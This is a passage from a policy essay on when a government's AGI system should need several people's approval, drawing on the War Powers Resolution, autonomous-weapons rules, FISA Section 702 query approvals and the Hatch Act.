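Exemptions can also make the list ineffective. The Department of Homeland Security adopted M-25-21's definition of high-impact AI in a directive that took effect in September 2026, but the directive also lets the department's chief AI officer waive any requirement, including the department's own bans. MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits* notes that the officer must consult colleagues, record the reasons and stay within the law and government-wide policy. Critics quoted in FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* object that waivers get no independent review and never expire. The 2024 White House framework was stricter,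 allowing waivers only for safeguards such as testing, and for at most a year unless renewed. In the hybrid, a rebuttal should apply to one request, and approvers should be able to overturn it before the system acts.

A list revised every six months may be out of date for a system whose abilities change faster than that. Publishing the list also shows officials what to avoid saying if they want to evade approval. The classified annexes allowed by the 2024 framework would make evasion harder, but they would also keep outsiders from finding gaps in the list and objecting to them.

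Finally, anyone who can repeal the rule can avoid all of it. M-25-21 replaced a Biden administration memorandum but kept much of its content, including the waiver process, according to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*. But one sentence in a presidential memorandum ended the national security framework after less than two years. If a president needed five people's approval to rank his officials but could abolish the approvers with only his own signature, he would probably abolish them first. The hybrid would have to be in a statute, or at least require the approvers' consent to repeal it.

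## When should the use of force need several approvals?

The use of force seems the easiest case for multi-party approval, because most people agree that one person should not be able to start a war alone. The US Congress tried to prevent this with the War Powers Resolution of 1973, but the limit it set depends on the word "hostilities", which the resolution does not define.

### The word "hostilities"

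Congress passed the War Powers Resolution over President Nixon's veto in 1973, after years of war in Vietnam. Its stated purpose is to ensure that Congress and the president decide together whether American forces enter hostilities. A president who sends forces into actual or clearly imminent hostilities without a declaration of war must report to Congress within 48 hours. He must then end the operation within 60 days unless Congress declares war, authorises the operation or extends the deadline. He can take up to 30 more days if the troops need them to withdraw safely. Congress can also authorise force in advance, as it did in 2001 against those responsible for the September 11 attacks.

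A 1973 House committee report explains that the drafters chose "hostilities" because it was broader than "armed conflict" and would also cover a confrontation in which nobody had fired yet but there was a clear danger of fighting. Two years later, lawyers for the Ford administration told Congress that they took the word to mean American units actively exchanging fire with an enemy. The 60 days could begin before the first shot under the committee's reading, but might never begin under the administration's if only one side was shooting.

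The Resolution also has a more precise trigger, which requires the president to report when forces enter a foreign country "equipped for combat", unless they are there only for supply, replacement, repair or training. Checking whether soldiers are carrying ammunition is much easier than checking whether they are in hostilities. But this kind of report does not start the 60-day limit, and presidents rarely specify which kind of report they are sending.

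### Libya in 2011

The United States and its allies began bombing Libyan government forces on 19 March 2011. President Obama reported to Congress two days later, so the War Powers Resolution's 60-day limit on fighting without congressional authorisation ended on 20 May. By then NATO had taken command and American forces were mostly refuelling aircraft and supplying intelligence, though American drones and jets still attacked some targets. Obama continued the operation after the deadline without authorisation from Congress.

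Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, defended him before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee on 28 June. Koh accepted that the Resolution was constitutional, but argued that Libya did not involve the kind of hostilities Congress had in mind in 1973. He gave four reasons:

- The mission was limited, because American forces were supporting a NATO operation to protect civilians.
- The exposure of American forces was limited. None had died, and there were no ground troops.
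- The risk of escalation was limited.
- The military means were limited, and most of the bombing was by allies.

Koh relied on the combination of these and did not claim that any one was enough. He also argued that Congress had left the meaning of "hostilities" open on purpose, and that a rigid reading could force a president to abandon allies halfway through an operation. His critics replied that months of bombing another country's army are hostilities in any ordinary sense. The New York Times reported that senior lawyers at the Pentagon and the Justice Department had also disagreed with the reading Obama adopted.

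On 24 June the House of Representatives voted 295 to 123 against authorising the operation and 238 to 180 against a bill to cut off much of its funding. Ten members of the House sued the president, but a court ruled that they had no standing. The operation continued until October without Congress approving or stopping it.

### Boats, Venezuela and Iran

On 2 September 2025 American forces began destroying boats that the government said were carrying drugs from Latin America. President Trump reported to Congress on 4 September, so the War Powers Resolution's 60-day limit ended on 3 November, by which time the strikes had killed more than sixty people. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel told lawmakers that the strikes were not hostilities, because drones carried out most of them and the boats' crews were too far away to endanger any American. On this view, the Resolution exists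 to stop presidents from putting American troops in danger, which was a large part of Congress's concern after Vietnam.

Critics pointed out that the government had also told Congress it was in an armed conflict with drug cartels, and asked how there could be an armed conflict without hostilities. The 1973 committee report supports the critics because it treats hostilities as broader than armed conflict, though the government could answer that the two terms come from different bodies of law. In October the Senate voted 51 to 48 against a resolution to stop the strikes, and in December the House rejected another by 216 to 210.

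The 60-day limit had no effect on the American operation in Venezuela, which was over within hours. On 3 January 2026 American forces bombed targets around Caracas, captured President Nicolás Maduro and flew him to New York. The administration described this as military support for an arrest, and its lawyers concluded that it was too limited to be a war in the constitutional sense. On 8 January the Senate voted 52 to 47 to take up a resolution against further attacks. Six days later, Republican leaders argued that American forces were no longer in hostilities, so the resolution did not qualify for the law's fast procedure. The Senate agreed by 51 to 50, with Vice President Vance breaking the tie. A similar resolution in the House failed on a tied vote.

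In Iran nobody could argue that the risk to Americans was low. The United States and Israel began a large bombing campaign on 28 February 2026, and Iranian attacks killed American service members in the first days. In the war's first week, both houses rejected resolutions to end it, by 53 to 47 in the Senate and 219 to 212 in the House. Trump had reported to Congress on 2 March, so the 60-day limit expired on 1 May. That day he wrote to Congress that the hostilities had terminated, because the two sides had not exchanged fire since a ceasefire in early April. The administration argued that the limit applies only to hostilities, and so no longer applied once the shooting had stopped. Critics objected that the American navy was still blockading Iranian ports, and that the Resolution does not allow a ceasefire to pause the 60 days.

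### When no American is at risk

Koh counted low risk to American forces as one reason among four. In 2025 it was the main argument. Autonomous weapons would make low risk normal. If the United States sent 5,000 armed drones against a country whose weapons could not reach the drones' bases, the drones might kill ten thousand people without endangering a single American soldier. On the 2025 reading, a president could continue such attacks for years without asking Congress.

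Replacing soldiers with drones would remove the check that comes from soldiers' power to refuse orders. If the law requires the legislature's consent based on the danger to soldiers, the government would also no longer have to seek that consent.

An effect threshold for force should depend on what the weapons may do to other people, whether a person or a machine operates them. Low risk to a country's own forces matters, because voters care about it and a war without casualties on their side may be easier to end. But the victims of a remote attack can retaliate against civilians, and a government that can kill abroad at no risk to itself has less reason to hesitate.

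The other two disputes affect the timing of approval. A 60-day grace period does not constrain an operation that lasts one night, so approvers have to consent beforehand. If consent lapses on a fixed date, a government cannot prolong an operation by disputing whether a ceasefire has ended it.

### Who may command autonomous weapons?

In the appendix to its report on coups, Forethought suggests several rules for autonomous weapons. One, which it calls more speculative, would ban such weapons from firing on a country's own citizens. They could operate abroad, or at home against foreign invaders or hostile AI systems. If citizens rebelled, only the human army could respond.

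A ban suits this case better than an approval rule, because the approvers may belong to the government that the rebels oppose. The ban's weak point is its exception for invaders. A president could claim that protesters were foreign agents, and the weapons would need some way to tell the difference. Forethought concedes that the ban could have dangerous edge cases and wants many independent teams to search for them before a military deploys the weapons.

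Forethought's safeguards for military orders also aim to stop any one person from controlling too many autonomous weapons. Orders could pass down the chain of command, so that each junior officer controls only a small group. Orders to a large force could require approval from several people, with more approvers for larger changes in strategic objectives. For example, if a fleet of drones had orders to guard a border, two officers might be enough to move the patrol line by ten kilometres, while an order to cross the border might need seven people.

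The sliding scale is useful because the approval an order needs depends on how far it departs from what people have already approved. But somebody has to compare the new objective with the approved one, and an ambitious commander could cross a border through a series of changes that each seem too small to need more approval.

According to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials on 30 September 2026 to prepare an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027, under a four-star officer whom the Senate would have to confirm. Vincent (2026) reported on 2 December that the project's leaders had since set near-term deadlines for the work (*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

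The command is still a proposal, and its commander might have to work through hundreds of officers, as Forethought recommends. But if one headquarters could direct thousands of weapons without those officers, it would concentrate the power that Forethought wants to divide.

### Three signatures for a weapon

The U.S. Department of Defense already requires several senior officials to approve some autonomous weapons. Its directive *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) sets this requirement and defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator.

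Three officials must approve such a weapon before formal development: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The same officials must approve it again before the military can use it, except that the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research and engineering. They check, among other things, that commanders can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" and that the weapon stays within the time and area its commander intended. They must review it again if its algorithms, missions, targets or surroundings change substantially.

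The most important of the review's several exemptions is for semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets an operator has selected. The operator may choose a group, such as a particular formation of tanks, but not a whole class, such as every tank of one model. Some defensive systems are also exempt, and the directive does not apply to cyber capabilities or to systems that are not weapons. If there is an urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review at the request of any one of the reviewing officials.

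This is multi-party approval, but only of a weapon's design. Once the three officials approve a drone, they do not vote on where commanders send it. They are also not very independent, since all serve in one department under one president.

The directive would not cover most of what an AGI system did in a war. If the system proposes 200 targets and an officer accepts each one after a glance, the missiles fired at them count as semi-autonomous under the directive, because an operator selected the targets. The system that found the targets may not count as a weapon.

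The 2023 directive replaced a 2012 version, and Garamone (2023), in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, reported that the core of the policy had not changed. The White House memorandum of June 2026 also required the department to update the directive by 3 September and review it every year. It is unclear whether the department has issued the update, so parts of the 2023 text may no longer apply.

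The Pentagon's definitions may well change. Tan (2026) argued in July, in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, that they need updating because people cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the department about the directive and asked what safeguards would protect civilians in countries that host such weapons.

### A human being involved

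Presidents Trump and Xi discussed military AI in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports how the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described their agreement the next day. He said that people should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". He then said, more narrowly, that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved."

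These versions differ in scope. "Any military decisions" would include the choice of a convoy's route, while the last version covers only the launch of a major operation, not what happens afterwards. The American broadcaster VOA reported that the agreement did not appear in any statement released after the talks, so there is no written text to settle the matter. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes a vaguer account from China's official news agency, in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control.

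"Major" could cause the same trouble as "hostilities". TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be involved* notes that the US and Chinese governments still have to decide which operations are major and how much human participation is enough. In 2024, both governments affirmed in their own accounts of a meeting that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to Báo Gia Lai's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc tuyên bố nhất trí duy trì*, a Vietnamese newspaper report. That earlier understanding was easier to apply because everyone knows what a nuclear weapon is.

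The Shenzhen understanding would not require multi-party approval even if it clearly defined "major", because one president could satisfy it by giving one order to a million drones. Requiring a human decision protects against a machine starting a war by mistake. If the rule is also meant to protect against a leader who starts one on purpose, it needs to require approval from several people, including some the leader cannot dismiss.

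The people who approve the use of force also need their own information. Erskine and Miller (2026) warn in *Computer says, "war"* that people tend to trust and follow computers' recommendations, and that leaders may defer to an AI system about going to war because it seems to reason like a person. The system's advice is also hard to check afterwards because, as Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2025) observe in *Integrators at War*, nobody can know what would have happened if a government had not struck first.

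Suppose each of three approvers would miss an unlawful order one time in ten. If their mistakes are unrelated, all three will miss it one time in a thousand. But if half of each person's mistakes come from a misleading summary that the AGI system gives to all of them, all three will miss it about one time in twenty. At least one approver should therefore have staff who can examine the evidence without the system's help.

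An AI company could in principle be an outside check, but the White House memorandum directs national security agencies to ensure that no company can block the use of an AI system that troops depend on. The Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic had a dispute earlier in the year over limits on military use.

### Four tests of a draft trigger

For the invented government, a rule on force might read:

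> Five of the seven approvers must consent before the system chooses or ranks people or places to attack, or commands weapons that do so. Five must also consent before it issues orders that move forces equipped for combat into a foreign country, or off military land at home, and before it alters or disables a computer system without its owner's permission, or installs code that could do so later. These requirements apply whether or not the government's own personnel are at risk. Consent lapses after 30 days. The approvers may consent in advance to the automatic interception of incoming weapons, within stated limits of place, time and target. They may not allow autonomous weapons to fire on people inside the country, except an invading army.

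The draft gives different results from the Pentagon's directive in all four of these cases.

| Case | Senior review under the 2023 directive | Draft trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Target selection | Only for weapons that can choose their own targets | Approval needed, even if an officer confirms each target |
| Logistics planning | None | None for plans; approval for orders that move combat forces |
| Cyber operation | None | Approval needed to change or disable someone else's system |
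| Missile defence | None if an operator supervises it and it meets other conditions | Approval in advance |

**Target selection.** The word "ranks" is included because a military could otherwise describe the system's work as advice. The boundary between advice and decision is already shifting. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that American targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, envisages AI that "initiates actions with human monitoring". The Pentagon replied that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously and that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

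The draft covers target selection, but approvers could not review every target separately. In a war with 1,000 targets a day, an approver who spent three minutes on each would need fifty hours a day. The approvers would instead have to approve an operation, including its purpose, area, types of target and acceptable risk to civilians, and let officers choose targets within those limits. If the approved targets were airfields, officers would need new approval to add power stations. Forethought's sliding scale would fit here, with six votes required for a new type of target and all seven for a new country.

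An army supply unit that asks for the cheapest convoy route should get an answer without waiting for several approvals. So should a general who asks for a plan to invade a neighbour, since armed forces prepare plans for many wars they never fight. If every plan needed five approvals, planners would stop using the system or approvers would stop reading the plans.

The draft therefore applies to orders and uses the phrase "equipped for combat" from the War Powers Resolution. This helps it cover exercises, which can hide preparations for war. Russia described some of its troop movements near Ukraine as exercises before it invaded in February 2022. Under the draft, the stated purpose would not matter once armed units left military land.

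Officers could still take the system's plan and write the orders themselves. The danger from this gap is limited because the plan then depends on people who can refuse. A more serious gap is that a supply unit could send fuel, food and ammunition to the border for weeks without moving any combat forces, and each delivery would look routine.

For cyber operations, the draft applies only when the system is about to change something that belongs to someone else, so it does not cover searching a network for weak points. The interior ministry could test its own computers freely, but it would need approval to shut down a foreign port's cranes or to hide code there that could shut them down later.

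The draft deliberately leaves out spying that only copies information. An intelligence agency might do this hundreds of times a day, and the approvers could not keep up. But access gained for spying can later be used for sabotage, so the system should at least log it for the multi-person review that Forethought proposes for cyber work.

Requiring approval is harder when a response must be fast. Erskine and Miller list automated responses to cyber attacks among the ways a machine could in effect start a war. The system should be free to disconnect its own government's network within milliseconds, but not to attack the computers that seem responsible, because they may be hospital computers that the attacker has taken over.

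**Missile defence.** A missile travelling at one kilometre per second arrives forty seconds after a radar detects it forty kilometres away. Five approvers could not read a request in that time. The U.S. Department of Defense exempts some defences against sudden or overwhelming attacks from its senior review. To be exempt, a defence must allow an operator to intervene, target only objects, and protect either deployed unmanned vehicles or places and vehicles with people in or on them.

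The draft keeps those conditions but requires the approvers to agree to them beforehand. For example, they could allow a battery to intercept missiles within 50 kilometres of a city for 30 days, supervised by one officer who can stop it. The permission would cover shooting down an incoming missile but not attacking the base that launched it, because attacking the base is a new use of force and might start a war.

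Advance consent cannot prevent a mistaken identification. In March 2003 an American Patriot battery mistook a British Tornado jet for a missile and shot it down, killing both crew members. Approvers could not have stopped that in time, but they could make their consent lapse after any such error, so that the battery could not return to automatic fire until they had reviewed what went wrong.

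## When should domestic surveillance need several approvals?

The FBI can search a database of intercepted messages for a named American without asking a judge, but since 2024 US law has required a second person at the bureau to approve the search first. The messages come from a programme aimed at foreigners under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA). The approval rule is a useful model for an AGI system because it applies to individual requests and the government publishes how often staff make them.

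### Collecting messages and searching them

Section 702, which Congress passed in 2008, lets intelligence agencies make American phone and internet companies hand over the communications of foreigners whom the agencies reasonably believe to be abroad. The agencies don't need a court order for each target. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, a panel of eleven federal judges, approves their procedures once a year, which works as a standing authorisation (one approval that covers many later actions). The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) estimates that the agencies had 349,823 targets in 2025.

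The agencies may not target Americans under Section 702, but they do collect messages between Americans and targets. Suppose an agency targets an engineer in Lyon who sells missile parts. Her emails to a cousin in Ohio go into the database. Months later, an FBI agent searches the database for the cousin's email address. That search is called a query, and the approval rules apply to it.

The FBI can search only part of the collection. It receives messages from targets relevant to its own full national security investigations. In 2025, these were about 3% of all targets, or roughly 10,600.

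### Who has to approve a query

In April 2024 the U.S. Congress passed a reform law that requires FBI staff to get a supervisor's or attorney's approval before any query about an American. The U.S. Code requires higher-level approval for some groups, and an attorney must approve any batch of queries that staff run at once for the same reason.

| Subject of the query | Who at the FBI must approve it first |
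|---|---|
| An ordinary American | A supervisor or an attorney |
| A batch with at least one American in it | An attorney |
| A religious organisation | An attorney |
| An elected official, political appointee, candidate, political organisation or journalist | The deputy director |
| Anyone, if the query could help prevent death or serious injury | Nobody, for an ordinary query |

A government summary, *How the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act (RISAA) Strengthens Privacy*, mentions only attorneys as approvers for queries about Americans, but under the statute supervisors can approve them too. The FBI's querying procedures (2025) let staff depart from the rules in an emergency to protect someone's life, if they record the search terms and report what they did.

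The agent must also explain in writing why the query is likely to find foreign intelligence. With narrow exceptions, the agent may not search only for evidence of a crime. The Justice Department must audit every query about an American within 180 days.

These rules add one approver to each query, always someone who works for the FBI. The deputy director outranks a supervisor but reports to a director whom the president can dismiss. A query about the president's election opponent would therefore need no approval from anyone outside the president's administration.

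### The FBI's compliance record

Justice Department reviewers saw improper queries rise sharply from about 2016, according to the department's internal watchdog, the Office of the Inspector General. The reviewers blamed many of these queries on "fundamental misunderstandings" of the rules among FBI staff. Many were run in large batches, where one badly chosen search setting could make many queries improper at once. In 2018 the surveillance court found that the FBI's practice was inconsistent with both Section 702 and the Fourth Amendment, which protects against unreasonable searches.

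Between 2020 and early 2022, FBI staff ran more than 278,000 searches that did not meet the legal standard, according to *FBI Section 702 query violations*, an online reference article. The public learned of them in 2023, when the government declassified court opinions. Staff had searched for Black Lives Matter protesters, people involved in the January 2021 attack on the Capitol, journalists, members of Congress, crime victims and 19,000 donors to one congressional campaign. Justice Department reviewers decided that only eight of the donor search terms had enough connection to foreign influence to justify a search.

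The number of queries about Americans then fell steeply:

| Year to November | FBI queries about Americans |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 119,383 |
| 2023 | 57,094 |
| 2024 | 5,518 |
| 2025 | 7,413 |

*FISA Section 702 By The Numbers*, a government fact sheet, presents this as a 94% drop. The 2024 law cannot explain the whole drop, because more than half of it came before Congress passed the law. ODNI acknowledges that the law partly codified changes the FBI had already made. ODNI calls the latest rise slight, although it was 34%.

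The figures count unique search terms, not searches. If ten agents look up the same email address forty times, the FBI reports one query. But if a batch of fifty terms includes one American, the FBI reports fifty. Just over half of the terms in 2025 concerned people the FBI was already investigating, and 786 were mainly meant to protect the person, such as the victim of a cyber attack.

The inspector general found that 98.6% of queries in the year to April 2025 followed the rules, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*. At that rate, 7,413 queries would include about a hundred improper ones, far fewer than the earlier 278,000 in little more than two years. But the inspector general could not conclude that the problems were "entirely in the past", and found that the FBI's auditing office was understaffed and about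 to merge into another division.

### Reading messages without a query

The official figures include only what the FBI treats as a query. The surveillance court signed an opinion on 17 March 2026, and the government had still not published it in late October, six weeks after the legal deadline. According to press accounts summarised by IBTimes UK, the court objected to filters that let analysts reach Americans' messages without the approval, written reasons and records that the law requires.

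A filter narrows results that an analyst already has. The analyst could open the Lyon engineer's messages, which needs no special approval because she is a foreign target, and then filter them to show only those she sent to her cousin. The analyst would read the same emails as the agent who typed in the cousin's address, but the system might not log a query about an American.

The FBI had a tool like this called the "participants filter", according to Mediafax's *Guvernul SUA ține secretă o hotărâre*, a Romanian report based on a Wired article. In February 2025 the Justice Department told the court that the tool had run searches the FBI had not properly counted. The FBI switched it off in March and later restored it with changes the department approved. The 2026 opinion reportedly covers such filters more broadly. It treats narrowing results to one American's messages as a search for that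 person, and orders the government to rebuild the filters. The government has reportedly appealed.

In *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, Laperruque (2026) argues that the filters let staff read Americans' messages without an audit or an entry in the yearly count. If he is right, the 98.6% compliance rate covers only the queries the FBI logged. Goitein (2026), of the Brennan Center for Justice, had told Congress in January that the true number of searches might be much higher because the FBI doesn't track them all. Until the government publishes the opinion, outsiders can't tell how many messages staff read this way, or whether anyone meant to avoid the rules.

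This kind of evasion can be unintentional. An engineer might add a filter just to save analysts time, and an approval rule that depended on the word "query" would then cover less than before.

### The argument over a warrant

The government says that more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on Section 702, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), an article from the online community anoni.net. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) says queries help agents find connections between people and identify victims of cyber attacks. A query can also clear someone who shares a terrorist's name.

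*Section 702*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, makes a legal argument against requiring a warrant to read messages the government already holds lawfully. It compares reading them to getting a suspect's tax return from the tax authority, which needs no warrant. The surveillance court has held four times that a query is not a separate search under the Fourth Amendment.

The 60% figure shows the value of collecting foreigners' messages, and a warrant rule for queries about Americans would not stop that collection. The government would have a stronger case if it showed how often those queries found something important that waiting for a judge would have delayed. The tax comparison is also imperfect, because a taxpayer knows he is sending his return to the government, while the cousin in Ohio thinks he is writing to a relative.

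The FBI reported that no emergency led it to skip approval for a batch query in the year to November 2025. Internal approval therefore seems quick enough for batch queries, though court approval would take longer.

Supporters of a warrant requirement want someone outside the FBI to decide whether it can run such queries. In *United States v. Hasbajrami*, a federal district court became the first to rule that the FBI needs a warrant for these queries unless an exception applies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement*. The case then went to an appeals court for the second time.

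The blogger Locke Step points out in *The Writ Rides the Defense Bill* that to get a warrant, an agent has to swear to a set of facts that others can check later. An inspector general went line by line through the FBI's applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former adviser to Trump's campaign, and found seventeen significant errors and omissions. Since 2024 the FBI has had to give written reasons for a query too, but the agent doesn't swear to them before a judge.

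A warrant rule would also take less work now that there are fewer queries. If a judge spent half an hour on each of the 7,413 terms, the work would take about 3,700 hours a year, enough for two or three full-time judges. At the 2022 level, it would have taken nearly 60,000 hours and more than thirty judges. Agents would also need time to write the applications. A judge could not find probable cause against someone whose only connection to a crime is being hacked, so the law would have to let victims consent instead.

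### The lapse of June 2026

Section 702 was due to expire in April 2026. Congress extended it briefly but could not agree on a longer renewal. On 29 April the House voted 235 to 191 to renew it until 2029 and to require attorneys, instead of supervisors, to approve the FBI's queries. On 5 June the Senate voted 52 to 47 against taking up the bill, according to *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* in the newsletter Banner and Backbone. On 11 June the House rejected a short extension by 218 to 198. Democrats opposed it because Bill Pulte, a housing official, was acting director of national intelligence, and some Republicans opposed it because it lacked a warrant requirement. Section 702 lapsed the next day.

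The agencies went on collecting messages after the lapse. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that existing court orders stay in force until they expire, and that the surveillance court had reportedly approved another year in March. Those orders run until 17 March 2027. According to Banner and Backbone, Jay Clayton, the new director of national intelligence, told Congress in November that the lapse had not substantially reduced the number of messages collected. He still wanted a quick renewal, in case internet companies refused to cooperate.

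The administration wants Congress to renew Section 702 before Democrats take control of both houses in January, and some senators hope to attach a renewal to the annual defence bill. Negotiators had not settled this by 18 November, and *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*, published on 4 December, mentions no later decision. President Trump has said he will oppose a renewal unless Congress also passes his elections bill.

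The query rules were part of Section 702, so they lapsed with it, although they should still apply while the current court orders last. A government that copies these rules should keep them in force as long as it holds the data, even if it loses the power to collect more.

### When nobody types a name

An official with an AGI system could learn about the cousin in Ohio without a query or a filter. He could ask for a summary of the engineer's American contacts. He could also tell the system to watch the database and report anything unusual, and that one request could then produce findings for months.

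The system might also infer things that nobody wrote down. If a woman's phone is at a clinic every other Tuesday and she has stopped buying wine, it might conclude that she is pregnant, even if her messages never mention it.

Government agencies buy personal information from companies that collect and resell it, and Section 702's query rules do not apply to that data. Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public* reports that more than two dozen groups, including the American Civil Liberties Union, asked congressional leaders in November 2026 to close this "data broker loophole". The groups argued that AI makes it cheaper to analyse Americans' data "at scale to reveal our habits, associations, and beliefs".

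The groups are campaigning for a change in the law, but their point about cost is plausible. If an analyst takes a day to reconstruct one person's movements from phone records, four analysts would need about a year to do the same for a thousand people, while an AGI system might need only a few hours.

### A trigger based on what is learned

For the invented government, the rule could depend on what an official would learn about a person, however the system worked it out:

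An official needs approval before the system discloses, stores or acts on a sensitive claim about an identifiable person in the country. Sensitive claims are those about the content of private messages, location or movements (other than a home address), health or sex life, political activity, religious belief, personal contacts, or who is behind a phone number, photograph or other anonymous record. This applies whether the system found or inferred the claim, and whether the government collected or bought the data. For up to ten people, a judge and a senior official from another agency must both consent. Five of the seven approvers must consent if the request covers more people, or if it concerns a politician, a journalist, a religious leader or anyone's political activity. Approval lasts 30 days. Officials need no approval for information that people gave the agency for the same task, or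 for a politician's public record. If a life is in danger, an official may proceed alone but must report to the approvers within 24 hours.

The panel is smaller because the FBI alone used about twenty search terms a day in 2025, and seven senior approvers could not study that many cases properly.

The system would apply the rule to its answer as well as to the request. If an official asked for a summary of 5,000 intercepted messages, neither he nor the approvers could know beforehand what the summary would reveal. The system would write it, find that it described the political activity of 340 people, and hold it back. It would tell the approvers how many people the summary covered and what kinds of claims it contained, without naming anyone. The official could also ask for a version without those claims and receive it immediately.

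Suppose an official asks whether a colleague has seen a psychiatrist. If the system paused for approval only when the answer was yes, the pause would reveal the answer. The system therefore has to pause whenever any possible answer would be sensitive.

The last item on the list covers the interior ministry's request to match telephone numbers to addresses. The ministry already knows that the numbers belong to marchers, so all it learns from the system is who they are. The tax office starts with a taxpayer's name and wants a new address, so it can still send its letters without approval. Police who want to trace three witnesses from their phone numbers would need approval from both the judge and the senior official.

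### A missing child, a fraud sweep and a protest

Suppose a nine-year-old girl has not come home from school, and the police ask the system to find her. The system would check her phone's location and perhaps read her stepfather's messages. The emergency clause lets the police start at once, much as the U.S. Code lets the FBI run a query without prior approval when someone's life may be in danger. The approvers would review the search the next day and could extend it if she was still missing.

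The emergency clause is also easy to abuse. A violent police officer could claim that his former wife had abducted their child, and the system might lead him to the shelter where she was hiding before any approver saw the request. The system should therefore always send the results of an emergency search to a duty team, not just to the officer who asked.

In the fraud sweep, the benefits ministry asks the system to check two million claims against its own payment records. The check needs no approval because the claimants gave the ministry this information so that it could assess their claims. Then the ministry buys phone location data to find people who say they live alone but spend most nights with a partner. The data reveals people's movements and personal contacts, so five approvers would have to consent. They would vote once on the method rather than on each claim.

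The approvers should ask how often the method is wrong. Suppose the system checks 2 million benefit claims, of which 1% are fraudulent, and it correctly flags 90% of the fraudulent claims but wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones. It would flag 18,000 fraudulent claims and 99,000 honest ones, so about 85% of the flagged claims would be honest. The approvers might reasonably refuse, or require an official to investigate each case before stopping anyone's payments. They could also exclude intelligence data from the search. US law has a similar restriction, which mostly bars the FBI from searching Section 702 data solely for evidence of a crime.

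Finally, suppose the interior ministry buys location data and asks for a map of the people who organised Saturday's march. The FBI's query rules would not cover this, because the data is not from Section 702. Even if it were, the rules would require the deputy director's approval only for queries about groups such as political organisations and their prominent members, which might not include a student who had started a group chat the week before. The draft rule would require five approvers, because the map shows people's political activity and contacts. Replacing the names with phone numbers would not remove that requirement, since the ministry could easily identify the owners. A traffic planner who asked only how many people marched, and along which streets, would need no approval.

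Five approvers who support the government might still agree to the map. A ban is safer here, because a government has few good reasons to want a list of people who organised a lawful protest. The ban should apply even if the ministry gives a second reason. This would close the loophole in the 2024 White House framework. If someone set fire to a shop during the march, the police could still ask which phones were beside the shop at the time, and the approvers could limit the search to that street and that hour.

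## Which electoral and partisan uses should be banned or need approval?

In its report on coups, Forethought recommends that a government's AI serve the public and carry out the official work of the institution that uses it, not help a person or party politically. The report illustrates the risk with a scenario in which a head of state gains sole access to AI with superhuman skill in political strategy, his party wins landslides, and he eventually becomes influential enough to dissolve the legislature.

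Few people would object to the rule in principle, but it is hard to apply because most of what a government does well also wins votes. Suppose a health minister asks the AGI system where to build forty clinics, and it picks the towns with the longest waiting lists. Patients may well vote for the government as a result, and there is nothing wrong with that. If the minister had asked which forty clinics would win the most seats, the system might still have chosen thirty of the same towns, and nobody could tell from the chosen sites alone which question he had asked.

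### The Hatch Act

The Hatch Act has restricted political work by United States federal employees since 1939. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Political Activities of Federal Employees* defines political activity as activity "directed toward the success or failure" of a party, a partisan group or a candidate for partisan office. Employees may not do this on duty, but most may canvass or manage a campaign in their free time. An employee may drive voters to the polls in her own car but not in a government one. An AGI system is like the government car because it always belongs to the public.

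The Act does not cover the president or vice president. The regulations also exempt independent contractors, so employees of a company that ran a national AGI project under contract might fall outside them.

The Office of Special Counsel, which investigates violations, has advised that expressing views about presidential candidates stops being political activity once the election is over.

Hatch Act enforcement is weakest against the most powerful officials. The Office of Special Counsel's *OSC Highlights Recent Hatch Act Enforcement Actions* (February 2026) describes three settlements, including one with an employee who repeatedly expressed support for a presidential candidate while giving a patient a mental health test on election day. For most employees, an independent board decides the penalty, which can be a fine of up to $1,000, dismissal or a ban on federal employment for up to five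 years. For cabinet members, the findings go to the president, according to UA.News' *At least nine Trump cabinet members named in complaints*. In 2019 the office recommended that President Trump remove his counsellor Kellyanne Conway as a repeat offender, according to Federal News Network's *What the Hatch Act's return to the status quo means for feds* (2025), but he kept her.

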